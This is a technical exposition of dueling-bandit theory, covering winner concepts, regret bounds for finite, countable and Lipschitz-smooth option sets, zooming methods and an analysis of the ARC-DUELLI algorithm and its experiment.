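With a common utility, K − 1 utility differences determine all the winning probabilities. Without one, there are K(K − 1)/2 separate probabilities, which is 45 for ten options and nearly 50 million for 10,000. The learner doesn't need to know all of them, but which ones it should estimate depends on the pattern of preferences.

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how many duels it takes to identify a Condorcet winner when nothing else is known about the preferences. The learner can either check that one option beats all the others, which takes about 1/Δ_i² duels for each rival i, or find, for every other option, an opponent that beats it, which need not be the winner.

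Suppose there are 1,000 options and the winner beats each of the others by a gap of only 0.01. Checking the winner directly against them takes on the order of 10 million duels. If each of the other options also loses to half of the options by a gap of 0.2, the learner can soon find one of those stronger opponents for it, and the total falls to the order of 50,000 duels. If each had only one such opponent, the search would take about 25 million duels, more than checking the winner directly.

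These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which can be substantial because the upper bound includes the sixth power of a logarithm. Saad and colleagues prove lower bounds that match apart from such factors, so no algorithm can avoid the extra duels needed to search for strong opponents. They also prove that certifying the result takes at least order log(1/δ) duels for each option that is not the winner, however favourable the preferences are.

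A cycle among the best options is a bigger problem, because then no Condorcet winner exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. A fourth option, D, loses to A and C with probability 0.6 each and to B with probability 0.9. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for a Condorcet winner, and some are harder to learn than others.

An option's Copeland score is the share of other options it beats, and a Copeland winner is an option with the highest score. Here A, B and C tie, with two wins each. We can measure regret by how far the scores of the shown options fall below the highest score. The learner can find a winner by determining which option wins in each pair, which takes at most order K² log T/Δ² duels if every gap is at least Δ. It can skip some of these duels by dropping options that have lost too often to catch up.

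No sublinear bound on Copeland regret holds for all gaps, because an option's Copeland score jumps when a winning probability crosses one half. If two options have a gap of 0.0001, a million duels are too few to tell reliably which is better, yet the better one has a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. Ordinary regret adds only 0.0001 each time the worse option is shown.

A Borda winner has the highest average probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In the example this is B, with an average of 0.63 against 0.53 for A and C, although B loses to A more often than not. B leads because of its large margin over D, so adding or removing a bad option can change the Borda winner. The Borda winner can also differ from the Condorcet winner, if one exists. In an example in *Combinatorial Pure Exploration of Dueling Bandit* (2020), the Condorcet winner beats every rival but has an average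 of only 0.615, lower than the Borda winner's.

The learner can estimate an option's Borda score by having it duel random opponents and treating the results as numerical rewards. Suppose it does this n times for each option, then shows the option with the best average from then on. Exploration adds regret of up to order Kn, and the remaining estimation error adds about T/√n. These are equal when n = (T/K)^(2/3), which gives regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), apart from logarithms. For ten options and a million duels, this is about 21,500, compared with 3,160 for √(KT).

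Even with a fixed number of options, no learner can get the Borda regret down to order √T in the worst case. Suppose two good options beat each other equally often and differ only by a small amount ε in how often they beat a bad third one. To learn which has the higher Borda score, the learner has to show the bad option about 1/ε² times, and each showing adds a fixed amount to the regret. Otherwise it risks regret proportional to ε in every round. With ε = T^(−1/3), the regret is of order T^(2/3) in either case.

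A von Neumann winner is a random mix of options such that a draw from it beats any fixed option with probability at least one half. Sui and colleagues trace its use in this setting to Dudík and colleagues (2015). In the example, the mix gives A, B and C a chance of one third each. A draw from it beats each of these three with probability one half, and D with probability 0.7. By a basic theorem of game theory, such a mix exists for any preferences over a finite set of options.

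Worst-case regret against this target is no higher than against a Condorcet winner. As Saha and Gaillard note, regret against a mix is an average of the regrets against its members, so their bound of order √(KT) still applies. But regret against the mix alone is too lenient a measure, because a learner that always shows A in the example has no regret even though C would beat A 60% of the time.

Their bound is stricter because it covers every fixed option, including C. The options shown over the whole run therefore form a mix that is close to a von Neumann winner. In expectation, no fixed option has a gap of more than about 4√(K/T) over a random draw from this mix. After a million duels with ten options, no option can beat such a draw with probability above 0.513. With 10,000 options the limit rises to 0.9, which is a very weak guarantee.

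## Is every infinite set beyond learning?

Some infinite sets of unrelated options can be learned, although the hidden-option case rules out a single sublinear regret bound for all utility functions on such a set. If the options can be put in a numbered list, a learner can have sublinear regret on each utility function taken separately. If good options are common enough to turn up in a random sample, the learner can have a single sublinear bound for every utility function that meets this condition.

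### Countable sets and separable spaces

A set is countable if its members fit into a numbered list, finite or infinite. For example, the set of all finite strings of letters is countable because we can list them from shortest to longest.

Corollary 4 of *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, by Bubeck and colleagues, covers numerical rewards between 0 and 1, with no assumption about how the options are related. It shows that a single learner can have sublinear expected regret on every such problem if and only if the set of options is countable.

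Theorem 4 is more general. It applies to metric spaces, which are sets with a distance between any two points, and assumes that the mean reward is continuous. A learner with sublinear regret on every problem then exists if and only if the space is separable, meaning that it contains a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. An interval is separable because the fractions in it form such a set. The set of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, with a distance of 1 between any two different sequences, is not separable, because there are uncountably many sequences and none is close to another.

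The corollary follows from the theorem if we set the distance between any two different options to 1. Every utility function is then continuous, because no option has others arbitrarily close to it. It also follows that a list then contains something close to an option only if it contains that option.

The proof of the theorem depends on whether some probability distribution gives positive probability to every nonempty open set, meaning every region that contains a small ball around each of its points. A separable space always has such a distribution. It contains a list of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space, and we can give the first listed point probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Every nonempty open set contains at least one listed point, so it has positive probability.

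For any continuous utility and any ε > 0, the options within ε of the highest utility include an open region, which has some probability p > 0. The chance that g random draws all miss this region is (1 − p)^g, which tends to zero as g grows. For example, if p = 0.001, the chance that 5,000 draws all miss it is 0.7%. The learner doesn't need to know p or where the region lies.

The learner also has to find out which of its draws are good. Bubeck and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks. In each block, the learner tries one new draw and then retries all the earlier ones. After n rounds, it recommends the option with the best average among its first √n/2 draws. After a million rounds, it compares 500 options, each tried more than 900 times. Both sources of error vanish as n grows, so the learner can achieve sublinear regret by alternating exploration with increasingly long use of its current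 recommendation.

If the space is not separable, it contains uncountably many balls that do not overlap. Under any probability distribution, at most ten of them can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have probability 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. A learner that picks from some distribution in each round therefore misses some of the balls. A utility that is 0 outside a missed ball and rises steadily to 1 at its centre is continuous, but the learner never picks a point where it is positive.

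### Working through a list with duels

The following argument extends the result of Bubeck and colleagues, who do not treat duels. The reduction from rewards to duels extends the negative half of their result to duels. On an uncountable set, their hard problems give a reward of 1 for one option and 0 for all others. A duel learner with sublinear regret on all of these problems would yield a reward learner that the corollary rules out.

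For the positive half, number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on.

1. Divide the duels into epochs, with 2^j duels in epoch j.
2. In epoch j, run a finite-set algorithm, such as the one by Saha and Gaillard, on options 1 to j only.
3. At the end of the epoch, discard the results and start again with one more option.

Suppose the best option is at position i. The epochs before it enters contain 2^i − 2 duels, and each adds at most 1 to the regret. From then on, epoch j adds at most 8√(j2^j) + 2. The bounds for successive epochs grow geometrically, so their sum is at most a constant times the last one, and altogether

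$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\le\; 2^i + 28\sqrt{T\log_2 T} + 2\log_2 T$$

The first term is constant for any fixed utility function, and the other two grow more slowly than T, so the average regret tends to zero for every utility function that has a best option.

If there is no best option, we can measure regret against the smallest number that no utility exceeds. For any ε > 0, some option has utility within ε of that number, and after the learner adds it to the options under consideration, average regret falls to order ε. Since ε is arbitrary, average regret tends to zero, though perhaps very slowly. The same argument covers continuous utilities on a separable space, where the learner works through a list containing points arbitrarily close to every point in the space.

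Adding one option per epoch is very slow. A learner could instead use the first 2^(j/2) options (rounded down) in epoch j. It would then reach option i within 2i² duels, but its regret after that would grow like T^(3/4) instead of √(T log T).

| Position of the best option | Duels before it enters, with j options in epoch j | Duels before it enters, with 2^(j/2) options in epoch j |
|---|---|---|
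| 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 510 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 16,382 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 1,048,574 |

Even the faster schedule is too slow to be useful for many countable sets. If strings over 26 letters are listed by length, more than five trillion come before the first ten-letter string, so the learner would need more than 10^25 duels to reach it.

### Each problem separately, or all at once

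The two kinds of guarantee differ in the order of their quantifiers. Write R_u(T) for the expected regret on utility function u.

- **Each problem separately:** for every u and every ε > 0, there is a number of duels T₀ such that R_u(T)/T < ε for all T ≥ T₀.
- **All problems at once:** for every ε > 0, there is a number of duels T₀ such that R_u(T)/T < ε for all T ≥ T₀ and every u.

In the first, T₀ may depend on u. In the second, one T₀ has to work for every u.

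Suppose the options are the whole numbers, one of them is good with Δ = 0.4, and the learner follows the faster schedule. For the first guarantee, an opponent chooses the position of the good option before we decide how long to wait. If it is position 1,000, the option enters after about a million duels, and the average loss eventually falls below any level we choose. For the second guarantee, we name the number of duels first. If we name a million, the learner will use only the first 724 options in that time, so the opponent chooses position 725 and the learner loses 0.4 in every duel. If we name a billion, the opponent can choose a later position with the same result.

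Someone who has to decide how many duels to run needs the second guarantee. Under the first, the average loss will eventually be small, but there is no set time by which this must happen, and the learner can never rule out a better option later in the list.

Both theorems also assume bounded rewards. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) constructs a countable set of options with unbounded rewards. The options are finite sequences of positive whole numbers. A sequence that matches the first k terms of an unknown target earns a reward of α^k, with α > 1, and a wrong guess incurs a penalty that also grows with k. A longer correct sequence always earns more, so there is no best option to measure regret against. In this example, neither a learner that always explores nor one that stops exploring is optimal.

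### When good options are common

A learner can have a uniform bound even when its options are unrelated, if it can draw new ones at random from a fixed distribution and draws good ones often enough. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) gives the example of searching for a biomarker, a single biological feature that performs best on average, when there are too many candidates to try each one.

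Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, describe how common good options are with a number β > 0. If u* is the highest possible utility, then for small ε

$$c_1\varepsilon^\beta \;\le\; P\big(u(x) \ge u^* - \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; c_2\varepsilon^\beta$$

where x is a random draw and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 10% of options are within 0.1 of the top and 1% are within 0.01, so β = 1. If only 1% are within 0.1 and 0.01% within 0.01, then β = 2. A small β means that good options are plentiful. The condition does not link the utility of one option to that of any other.

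A simple learner draws m options at the start and runs a finite-set algorithm on them for all T duels. The chance that all m draws miss the top ε is at most (1 − c₁ε^β)^m, so the best draw falls short of u* by order m^(−1/β) on average. This adds order T·m^(−1/β) to the regret. The algorithm also loses order √(mT) against the best of its draws. Drawing more options reduces the first loss and increases the second. The two are equal when m = T^(β/(β+2)), which gives

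$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\text{ of order }\; T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

The exponent is below 1 for every β, so the regret is sublinear. The bound is also uniform, because it depends on the utility function only through β and c₁.

With evenly spread utilities and a million duels, the learner draws 100 options. Under the linear link, the best of them falls 1/101 below the maximum utility on average, which adds about 9,900 to the regret over all the duels. The finite-set bound adds at most about 80,000, so the total is at most about 90,000, or 0.09 per duel.

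The hidden-option case on an infinite set fails the condition for every β, because the probability that a random draw is good is zero or can be as small as we like. It becomes easy if a fixed share q of the options has utility Δ and the rest have utility 0. *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2020) studies this version with numerical rewards. One of its algorithms draws two new options, tries each on the order of log T times, and discards both if their averages are close. Otherwise, it shows the one with the higher average for the rest of the run. The regret is of order log T for any fixed q > 0, but linear for q = 0.

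The procedure adapts easily to duels, since the learner can compare the two options directly. Suppose q = 1%, Δ = 0.4 and the learner has a million duels. A pair contains one good and one worthless option with probability 2q(1 − q), or about 2%, so the learner needs about 50 pairs on average. Each test takes about 725 duels for a gap of 0.2. The search therefore adds less than 15,000 to expected regret, compared with 400,000 for a learner that never finds a good option.

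### Sharper rates

The simple rate can be improved because the √(mT) bound covers the case where all m options are nearly tied. In a random sample, most options are clearly worse than the best, and a few trials are enough to drop them. Wang and colleagues use this for numerical rewards, with a version of UCB that also estimates how variable each option's rewards are. If β > 1, each draw adds only order log T to the regret on average, so m draws add order m log T. Ignoring logarithms, this equals the loss from an imperfect best draw when m = T^(β/(1+β)), and the regret is also of order T^(β/(1+β)). For β ≤ 1, the regret is of order √T if the best possible mean reward is below 1.

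The table compares the two rates for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| β | Draws in the simple method | Simple rate for duels | Sharper rate for rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 63,100 |

Wang and colleagues also prove that no learner can keep its total loss below order T^(β/(1+β)). To bring its loss per round down to ε, a learner has to find an option with a loss that small. This takes about ε^(−β) draws, most of which add a fixed amount of loss each. With ε = T^(−1/(1+β)), the loss from searching and the loss over the remaining rounds are both of order T^(β/(1+β)). The argument depends only on the number of draws, so it also applies to duels.

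If the best possible mean reward is exactly 1, a failure is strong evidence against an option, because the best options almost always give a reward of 1. Berry and colleagues used this in 1997 for evenly spread means. In one of their strategies, the learner plays an option until it first fails and then draws another, and it settles on the first option that succeeds √T times in a row. If √T options fail before any does this, it settles on the one with the most successes. The regret is at most 2√T, and no strategy can get below √(2T). Duels lack this advantage, because a duel between two nearly equal options is close to a fair coin flip however good they both are, so a loss is weak evidence.

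Most work on sampled options uses numerical rewards, while work on duels over infinite sets tends to assume some structure, such as the known features in Saha and Gopalan (2020), *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related method in which a language model generates several candidate answers and a knockout tournament picks one. That method is designed to produce a good final answer rather than to keep regret low along the way.

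Under the linear link, combining two existing methods gives the sharper rates for duels, though neither paper does this. In Doubler, the reduction by Ailon and colleagues, a bandit algorithm chooses the right-hand option and receives that option's wins as rewards. These rewards halve all differences in utility and shift every option's utility by the same amount, so β stays the same and the algorithm of Wang and colleagues can serve as the bandit algorithm.

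Doubler picks its left-hand options at random from the right-hand choices of the previous stretch of duels, so their average loss per duel equals the average right-hand loss in that stretch. Because the stretches double in length, summing the losses over all of them changes the bound only by a constant factor. Apart from logarithms, the regret from duels is of order T^(β/(1+β)) for β > 1 and √T for β ≤ 1. This matches the lower bound for β ≥ 1.

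### Not knowing how common good options are

These methods use β to decide how many options to draw. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) studies learners that are judged only on their final recommendation. When β is unknown, its method first estimates it, using √n of the n samples to try about n^(1/4) options n^(1/4) times each. For a million samples, this is about 32 options with 32 trials each. The method still assumes that some β describes the distribution.

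Another approach is to look for an option in the top share q of the distribution rather than the best one, as Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018) do in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*. This requires no assumption about how utilities are distributed near the maximum. With q = 1%, 299 draws include such an option with probability above 95%. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a similar idea for regret. This version of regret leaves out the best fraction q of the options and compares the learner with the best of the rest, so 1/q acts as the effective number of options.

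For duels, a learner can draw about ln(T)/q options at random and run a finite-set algorithm on them. The chance that none of them is in the top fraction q of the set is at most 1/T. Regret against an option at the threshold for that fraction is of order √(T log T/q), even if the set is infinite and the options are unrelated. This guarantee is useless in the hidden-option case, where almost every option has utility 0. The threshold is then also 0, so a learner that shows only options with utility 0 meets the guarantee.

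How common good options are also depends on the distribution the learner draws from. For points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional cube, Wang and colleagues calculate that β = d/a if the utility falls off around its maximum as the distance from it raised to the power a. A peak with straight sides has a = 1, so β is 1 on an interval and 10 in ten dimensions. In ten dimensions, the sharper rate for a million rounds is still about 0.28 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the peak shrinks to a single point, random draws miss it with probability one. A learner has no uniform guarantee when it faces infinitely many unrelated options and has no assurance that it can find the good ones.

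## How does Lipschitz smoothness make a continuum learnable?

A Lipschitz utility changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two options:

$$|u(x) - u(y)| \le L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(x,y)$$

Every good option therefore has good neighbours, so a learner can find a good region without trying the best point in it. From here on, the options are the points of a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and L = 1 unless stated otherwise. When d = 1, the cube is the dial from the first section.

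### What happens to the hidden option

Lipschitz smoothness rules out a single good point surrounded by worthless ones. A peak of height h must fall to zero over a distance of at least h, so its base is a cube with sides of at least 2h. About (2h)^(−d) such peaks fit side by side. For h = 0.1, 5 peaks fit on an interval and about 9.8 million fit in ten dimensions.

In the impossibility proof, the opponent could hide an option of fixed value Δ among as many others as it liked. Under Lipschitz smoothness, it can add hiding places only by making the hidden option less valuable. On an interval, a million hiding places leave room for a peak of height only 0.0000005. A learner that misses this peak in each of a million duels loses 0.5 in total under the linear link. In ten dimensions, about a million peaks of height 0.125 fit into the cube, and a learner that misses the right one in each of a million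 duels loses 125,000.

How much the Lipschitz condition helps depends on the distance. If every two different options are at distance 1, any utility function with values between 0 and 1 meets the condition, so the condition no longer relates the options to each other. The distance need not be geometric. In *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces*, Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013) give the example of a website with thousands of banner ads, sorted into a tree by product category. Two ads are close if they share a narrow category.

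### The upper bound from a grid

The simplest method is to cut the cube into cells with sides of length h and treat the K = h^(−d) cell centres as a finite set of options. Some centre is within h/2 of the best option, so its utility is at most h/2 lower. Using only the centres therefore adds at most order hT to the regret. Learning which centre is best adds order √(KT), by the bound for finite sets. Altogether,

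$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\text{ is of order }\; \sqrt{h^{-d}\,T} + hT$$

Smaller cells reduce the second term but increase the first. The two are equal when h = T^(−1/(d+2)), which gives regret of order

$$T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$$

The exponent is below 1 in every dimension, and the same bound holds for every utility with L = 1. The learner therefore has the uniform guarantee that is impossible with unrelated options. The table omits constants.

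| Dimensions (d) | Cell side at T = 1,000,000 | Cells | Regret | Duels for an average loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 10^8 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 19,300 | 139,000 | 10^14 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 100,000 | 316,000 | 10^24 |

The constants matter most in high dimensions. With the finite-set bound of 8√(KT) + 2 and the linear link, the regret on an interval is at most about 85,000 over a million duels. In ten dimensions, a learner that always shows the centre of the cube learns nothing but loses at most 0.5 per duel, because no option is more than 0.5 away. A grid with two cells per side has 1,024 options and a proven bound of 0.51 per duel, which is slightly worse. With three cells per side, the bound exceeds 1. A million duels are therefore too few for the bound to guarantee any benefit from learning on a grid.

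### The lower bound from peaks

No learner can beat this growth rate on every Lipschitz utility. Suppose the utility is flat except for one peak of height h, which could be at any of about (2h)^(−d) places. Under the linear link, the top of the peak has a gap of h/2 over a flat option, so detecting it takes order 1/h² duels, and checking every place takes order h^(−(d+2)). A learner with fewer duels than that will often miss the peak and lose order h per duel. We can choose h of order T^(−1/(d+2)) so that T duels are just too few. The total loss is then of order hT = T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which matches the upper bound.

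Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, prove a version of this for numerical rewards:

$$\text{worst-case regret} \;\ge\; 0.15\, L^{d/(d+2)}\, T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$$

The constant in the lower bound looks too high. The last step of the proof multiplies a number close to 0.15 by 1/4, which supports a constant of about 0.037. This doesn't change the growth rate, which also applies to duels with the linear link through the reduction from rewards. With the smaller constant, the worst-case regret for a million duels is at least about 290 on an interval and 11,000 in ten dimensions. Since the proven upper bound on an interval is 85,000, the bounds determine the growth rate much more precisely than the regret itself.

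### Zooming

A grid covers bad regions as finely as good ones, and it doesn't change as the learner gathers data. A fixed grid is good enough in the worst case because the hard utility functions are flat almost everywhere, so there is little to rule out. Kleinberg and colleagues call the functions in the lower-bound proof contrived and ask what is possible on more benign ones.

With zooming, the learner starts with large regions and refines only those that may still contain the best option. Suppose utility on an interval falls linearly on each side of its maximum. Once the learner has accurately compared regions of length r, only those within a distance of order r from the maximum remain. There are few such regions, however small r is, so the learner never has to test many at once.

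The zooming dimension d_z measures how well this works. Sharma and colleagues define it as a number for which at most a constant times ε^(−d_z) balls of radius ε cover all options within a preference gap of ε from the best. If the utility falls off as the distance from a single maximum raised to the power a, with a ≥ 1, the near-best options fill a ball of radius about ε^(1/a). Covering that ball takes about ε^(−d(1−1/a)) balls of radius ε, so d_z = d(1 − 1/a). A straight-sided peak (a = 1) therefore has d_z = 0 in any dimension, and a smooth quadratic peak (a = 2) has d_z = d/2.

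With zooming, regret is of order T^((d_z+1)/(d_z+2)), up to logarithmic factors, which is the grid's rate with d_z in place of d. The table gives examples in two dimensions, where the grid's rate is T^(3/4), or 1,000,000 for 10^8 rounds.

| Utility near the best options | d_z | Growth of regret | At T = 10^8, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-sided peak | 0 | √T | 10,000 |
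| Quadratic peak | 1 | T^(2/3) | 215,000 |
| Ring of equally good options | 1 | T^(2/3) | 215,000 |
| Cubic peak | 4/3 | T^(7/10) | 398,000 |
| Square plateau of equally good options | 2 | T^(3/4) | 1,000,000 |

The last row is odd because a plateau is easy to find. In one of Sharma and colleagues' test cases, the plateau covers 9% of the square, so random draws hit it quickly. If the learner knows roughly how large the plateau is, the sampling method from the previous section has regret of order √(T log T/0.09), or about 143,000 for 10^8 duels. Zooming has a worse bound because the learner keeps splitting and retesting regions that are equally good.

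The comparison reverses for a sharp peak in many dimensions. In ten dimensions, over a million rounds, the sharper sampling rate was about 0.28 per round, while the zooming rate for a straight-sided peak is 0.001. However, both figures leave out constants, which can be very large in ten dimensions.

Researchers developed these methods for numerical rewards. Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu trace the grid to a 2004 paper by Kleinberg, in which the options form an interval. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) introduced the zooming algorithm and the zooming dimension, and the paper by Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal is its definitive version. The zooming algorithm keeps a set of active options, favours those whose average reward plus a margin for uncertainty is high, and adds new ones where rewards have been high.

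In *X-Armed Bandits*, Bubeck and colleagues present the HOO algorithm (hierarchical optimistic optimisation), which searches the options using a binary tree. The root is the whole set of options, and each node splits its region between two children. A node's score is an optimistic estimate of the best reward in its region. It combines the average reward so far, a margin for sampling error and a margin for variation within the region. In each round, the algorithm follows the higher score down the tree, tries an option in the region it reaches and adds that region as a new node.

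HOO can use more detailed knowledge than a Lipschitz constant. If the learner knows that the reward falls off around its maxima as distance to the power a, it can use the ordinary distance raised to that power as its measure of distance. Near each maximum, the reward then falls in proportion to the new distance, and regret is of order √T, apart from logarithms, in any dimension. For a quadratic peak in ten dimensions and a million rounds, this reduces regret from 139,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

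### Why duels make zooming harder

A learner can apply a duel algorithm for finite sets directly to a grid. Zooming is harder because the learner has to decide which regions to drop, and win rates from different regions may not be comparable.

Suppose the options in region A have utility 0.5 and those in region B have utility 0.8. A learner that observes rewards would rank B higher. But if A's options duel an opponent with utility 0.1 and B's options duel one with utility 0.9, then under the linear link A's options win 70% of their duels and B's win only 45%. A learner that keeps the region with the higher win rate would therefore drop the better one. If both regions face the same opponent, with utility 0.6, A's options win 45% and B's win 60%, so the win rates rank the regions correctly.

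Sharma and colleagues build their algorithm, ARC-DUELLI, on this repair. They describe it as the first algorithm for noisy duels over general Lipschitz spaces whose guarantee depends on the zooming dimension. Most earlier duel algorithms for continuous sets assumed convexity and improved an option step by step through local comparisons.

### ARC-DUELLI step by step

The algorithm works in rounds, each consisting of many duels. In each round, it compares every cube it tests with the same reference option. The first reference is chosen at random. Cubes at depth h have sides of length r_h = 2^(−h+1), so depth 1 is the whole set and cubes at depth 2 have sides of 1/2. Round m goes as follows.

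1. Start with the whole set.
2. Draw n_h = 16 ln(T/δ)/r_h² options at random from the current cube and let each duel the reference once. The win rate minus one half estimates the cube's preference gap over the reference.
3. At depths below m, drop the cube if its estimated gap is too far below a benchmark from the previous round. Otherwise, split it into 2^d smaller cubes and repeat step 2 for each.
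4. At depth m, stop splitting and remember the cube with the highest estimated gap.
5. At the end of the round, draw a new reference from that cube. Then let n_m further options from the same cube duel the new reference, which gives the benchmark for the next round.

After the last round, the algorithm shows the final reference against itself until the duels run out. If they run out during a round, it discards that round's results and uses the reference from the last complete round.

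Step 5 matters because the next round measures every gap against the new reference. The old benchmark came from duels with the old reference, so reusing it would bring back the original problem.

The elimination rule in step 3 is to drop a cube C if

$$\text{benchmark} - \text{estimated gap of } C \;>\; 2r_h(1 + \Gamma)$$

where Γ is the steepest slope of the link function, 1/2 for the linear link and 1/4 for the logistic. Each estimate can be wrong for two reasons. Sampling error is at most r_h with high probability, which is why the number of duels grows like 1/r_h². The options within a cube also differ from each other in utility by up to r_h, which changes their gaps by up to Γr_h. Both the benchmark and the cube's estimate can therefore be off by r_h(1 + Γ), and their difference by twice as much.

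The cube containing the best option has a true gap at least as high as the benchmark's true value, so only these errors can make it look worse. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, they are never large enough to trigger the rule during the run. Bad cubes drop out as the threshold shrinks. Sharma and colleagues prove that every option in a surviving cube has a preference gap from the best option of at most a constant times r_h, where the constant is 18 under the linear link.

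### Regret, lower bound and memory

Testing a cube at depth h takes order 1/r_h² duels, apart from logarithms. Each adds order r_h to the regret, since both the cube's options and the reference are that close to the best. One cube therefore adds order 1/r_h. By the definition of the zooming dimension, order r_h^(−d_z) cubes survive at that depth, so together they add order r_h^(−(d_z+1)). If the algorithm stops refining at side length r, the final reference adds order rT over the remaining duels. The two losses are equal when r = T^(−1/(d_z+2)), and the regret is then of order

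$$T^{(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)}$$

apart from logarithms. Each round starts again from the whole set and repeats the tests at every depth, but the deepest cubes account for most of the regret. The repetition only multiplies the bound by a constant.

Under the linear link, this rate is the best possible, because the known lower bound for rewards has the same exponent and the reduction extends it to duels. On these problems, seeing only winners instead of numerical rewards does not change the growth rate.

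Zooming removes d from the exponent, but a factor that grows with d remains. Under the linear link with d_z = 0, the proof's bound on the number of surviving cubes contains the factor 74^d, which is about 5,500 in two dimensions and 5 × 10^18 in ten.

The algorithm needs only order d log T bits of memory. It works through the cubes one at a time and overwrites the counts for each when it is done, so it stores only the current cube, the best cube so far, two references and a few counters. HOO, by contrast, adds a node to its tree in every round.

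### The experiment

Sharma and colleagues tested ARC-DUELLI on a square of options with the logistic link, 10^8 duels and 50 runs. An option's utility was 1 minus the sum of two thirds of its distance to (0.3, 0.1) and one third of its distance to (0.9, 0.9), so the best option was (0.3, 0.1). They deliberately started with (0.9, 0.9) as the reference. In all runs, the reference moved close to the best option, and the gap between them shrank over several rounds before levelling off.

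ARC-DUELLI had much lower regret than Interleaved Filter on a uniform grid whose cells were as small as ARC-DUELLI's cubes at the same depth. Interleaved Filter is a weak baseline on a fine grid because its regret bound becomes very large when another option is almost as good as the best one, and neighbouring cells have almost the same utility. An algorithm with a √(KT) bound and a cell size chosen for the horizon would have been a harder test.

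The published sample sizes and threshold also do not seem to explain the result. In this test, no option has a gap of more than about 0.15 from the best. At depth 5, the rule drops a cube only if the difference exceeds 0.156, so it cannot drop any cube until depth 6. The algorithm must first complete round 6, which includes testing all 1,024 cubes at that depth. With δ = 1%, this takes about 386 million duels, almost four times the length of the run. The implementation presumably used smaller samples or a lower threshold. If so, the experiment supports the idea of a fixed reference but does not test the algorithm with the settings covered by the proof.

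The reference also approached the best options in tests with six other utility functions, including a ring, a plateau and two peaks of nearly equal height, and with five link functions. It still improved in three and four dimensions, but the algorithm completed fewer rounds because the number of cubes grows quickly with dimension.

### What the algorithm has to know

ARC-DUELLI takes the zooming dimension and the constant Γ as inputs. It also relies on a known Lipschitz constant for the utility, which the analysis sets to 1.

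The zooming dimension d_z only determines the number of rounds, which is log₂(T)/(d_z + 2), rounded up, plus 1. For T = 10^8 duels, this is 15 rounds if d_z = 0 and 8 if d_z = 2. Sharma and colleagues list the need to know d_z as a limitation. The zooming algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues, which is for numerical rewards, does not need to know d_z.

This limitation seems avoidable, though the argument for that is not in the paper. The learner can set d_z = 0, which gives the largest number of rounds. Let r = T^(−1/(d_z+2)) be the side length at which the learner would stop if it used the true zooming dimension d_z. Duels in cubes with sides longer than r add no more regret than before, up to logarithmic factors. Duels in smaller cubes each add regret of at most order r, and there are at most T of them, so together they add at most order rT. This is the same rate as before, so the extra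 rounds do little harm. Too few rounds would be worse, because the learner would settle on an option from too large a cube.

Choosing Γ is also a minor problem if the link is one of the usual ones. The steepest slope among the five links in the experiments is 1/2. A learner that uses this value when the link is logistic has a threshold of 3r_h instead of 2.5r_h, so it drops bad cubes somewhat later. Setting Γ too low is more dangerous, because the rule may then drop the cube with the best option.

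The Lipschitz constant of the utility matters more. With a general L, the threshold becomes 2r_h(1 + LΓ). For L = 10 and the linear link, this is 12r_h, four times as high as for L = 1. Bringing the threshold back to the same level requires cubes a quarter of the size, and in two dimensions each halving multiplies the number of comparisons needed to test a full layer by 16. If the learner assumes L = 1 and the true value is 10, the proof no longer guarantees that the learner keeps the best option.

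### Learning without the Lipschitz constant

A wrong value of L does less harm with a grid. If the learner chooses the cell size as though L were 1, its regret still grows like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), but with a larger factor. For example, on an interval with L = 8 and a million duels, the right cell size gives 400 cells, and the loss from the grid and the loss from learning are each about 20,000. Assuming L = 1 gives 100 cells, which lowers the loss from learning to 10,000 but raises the loss from the grid to 80,000.

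However, this guarantee holds for each L separately, not uniformly over all L. If L can be arbitrarily large, an opponent can choose a peak too narrow for the learner to find in T duels, just as in the hidden-option case. The learner needs at least an upper limit on L to know how many duels are enough.

For numerical rewards, Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu show how to get the best dependence on L without knowing L. The learner first tries random options in each of m^d equal cells and averages the results in each cell. It estimates L by multiplying the largest difference between neighbouring cells' averages by m and adding a margin for error. It then runs a finite-set algorithm on a grid chosen for the estimated L. *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026) extends an estimator of this kind to several learners acting at the same time.

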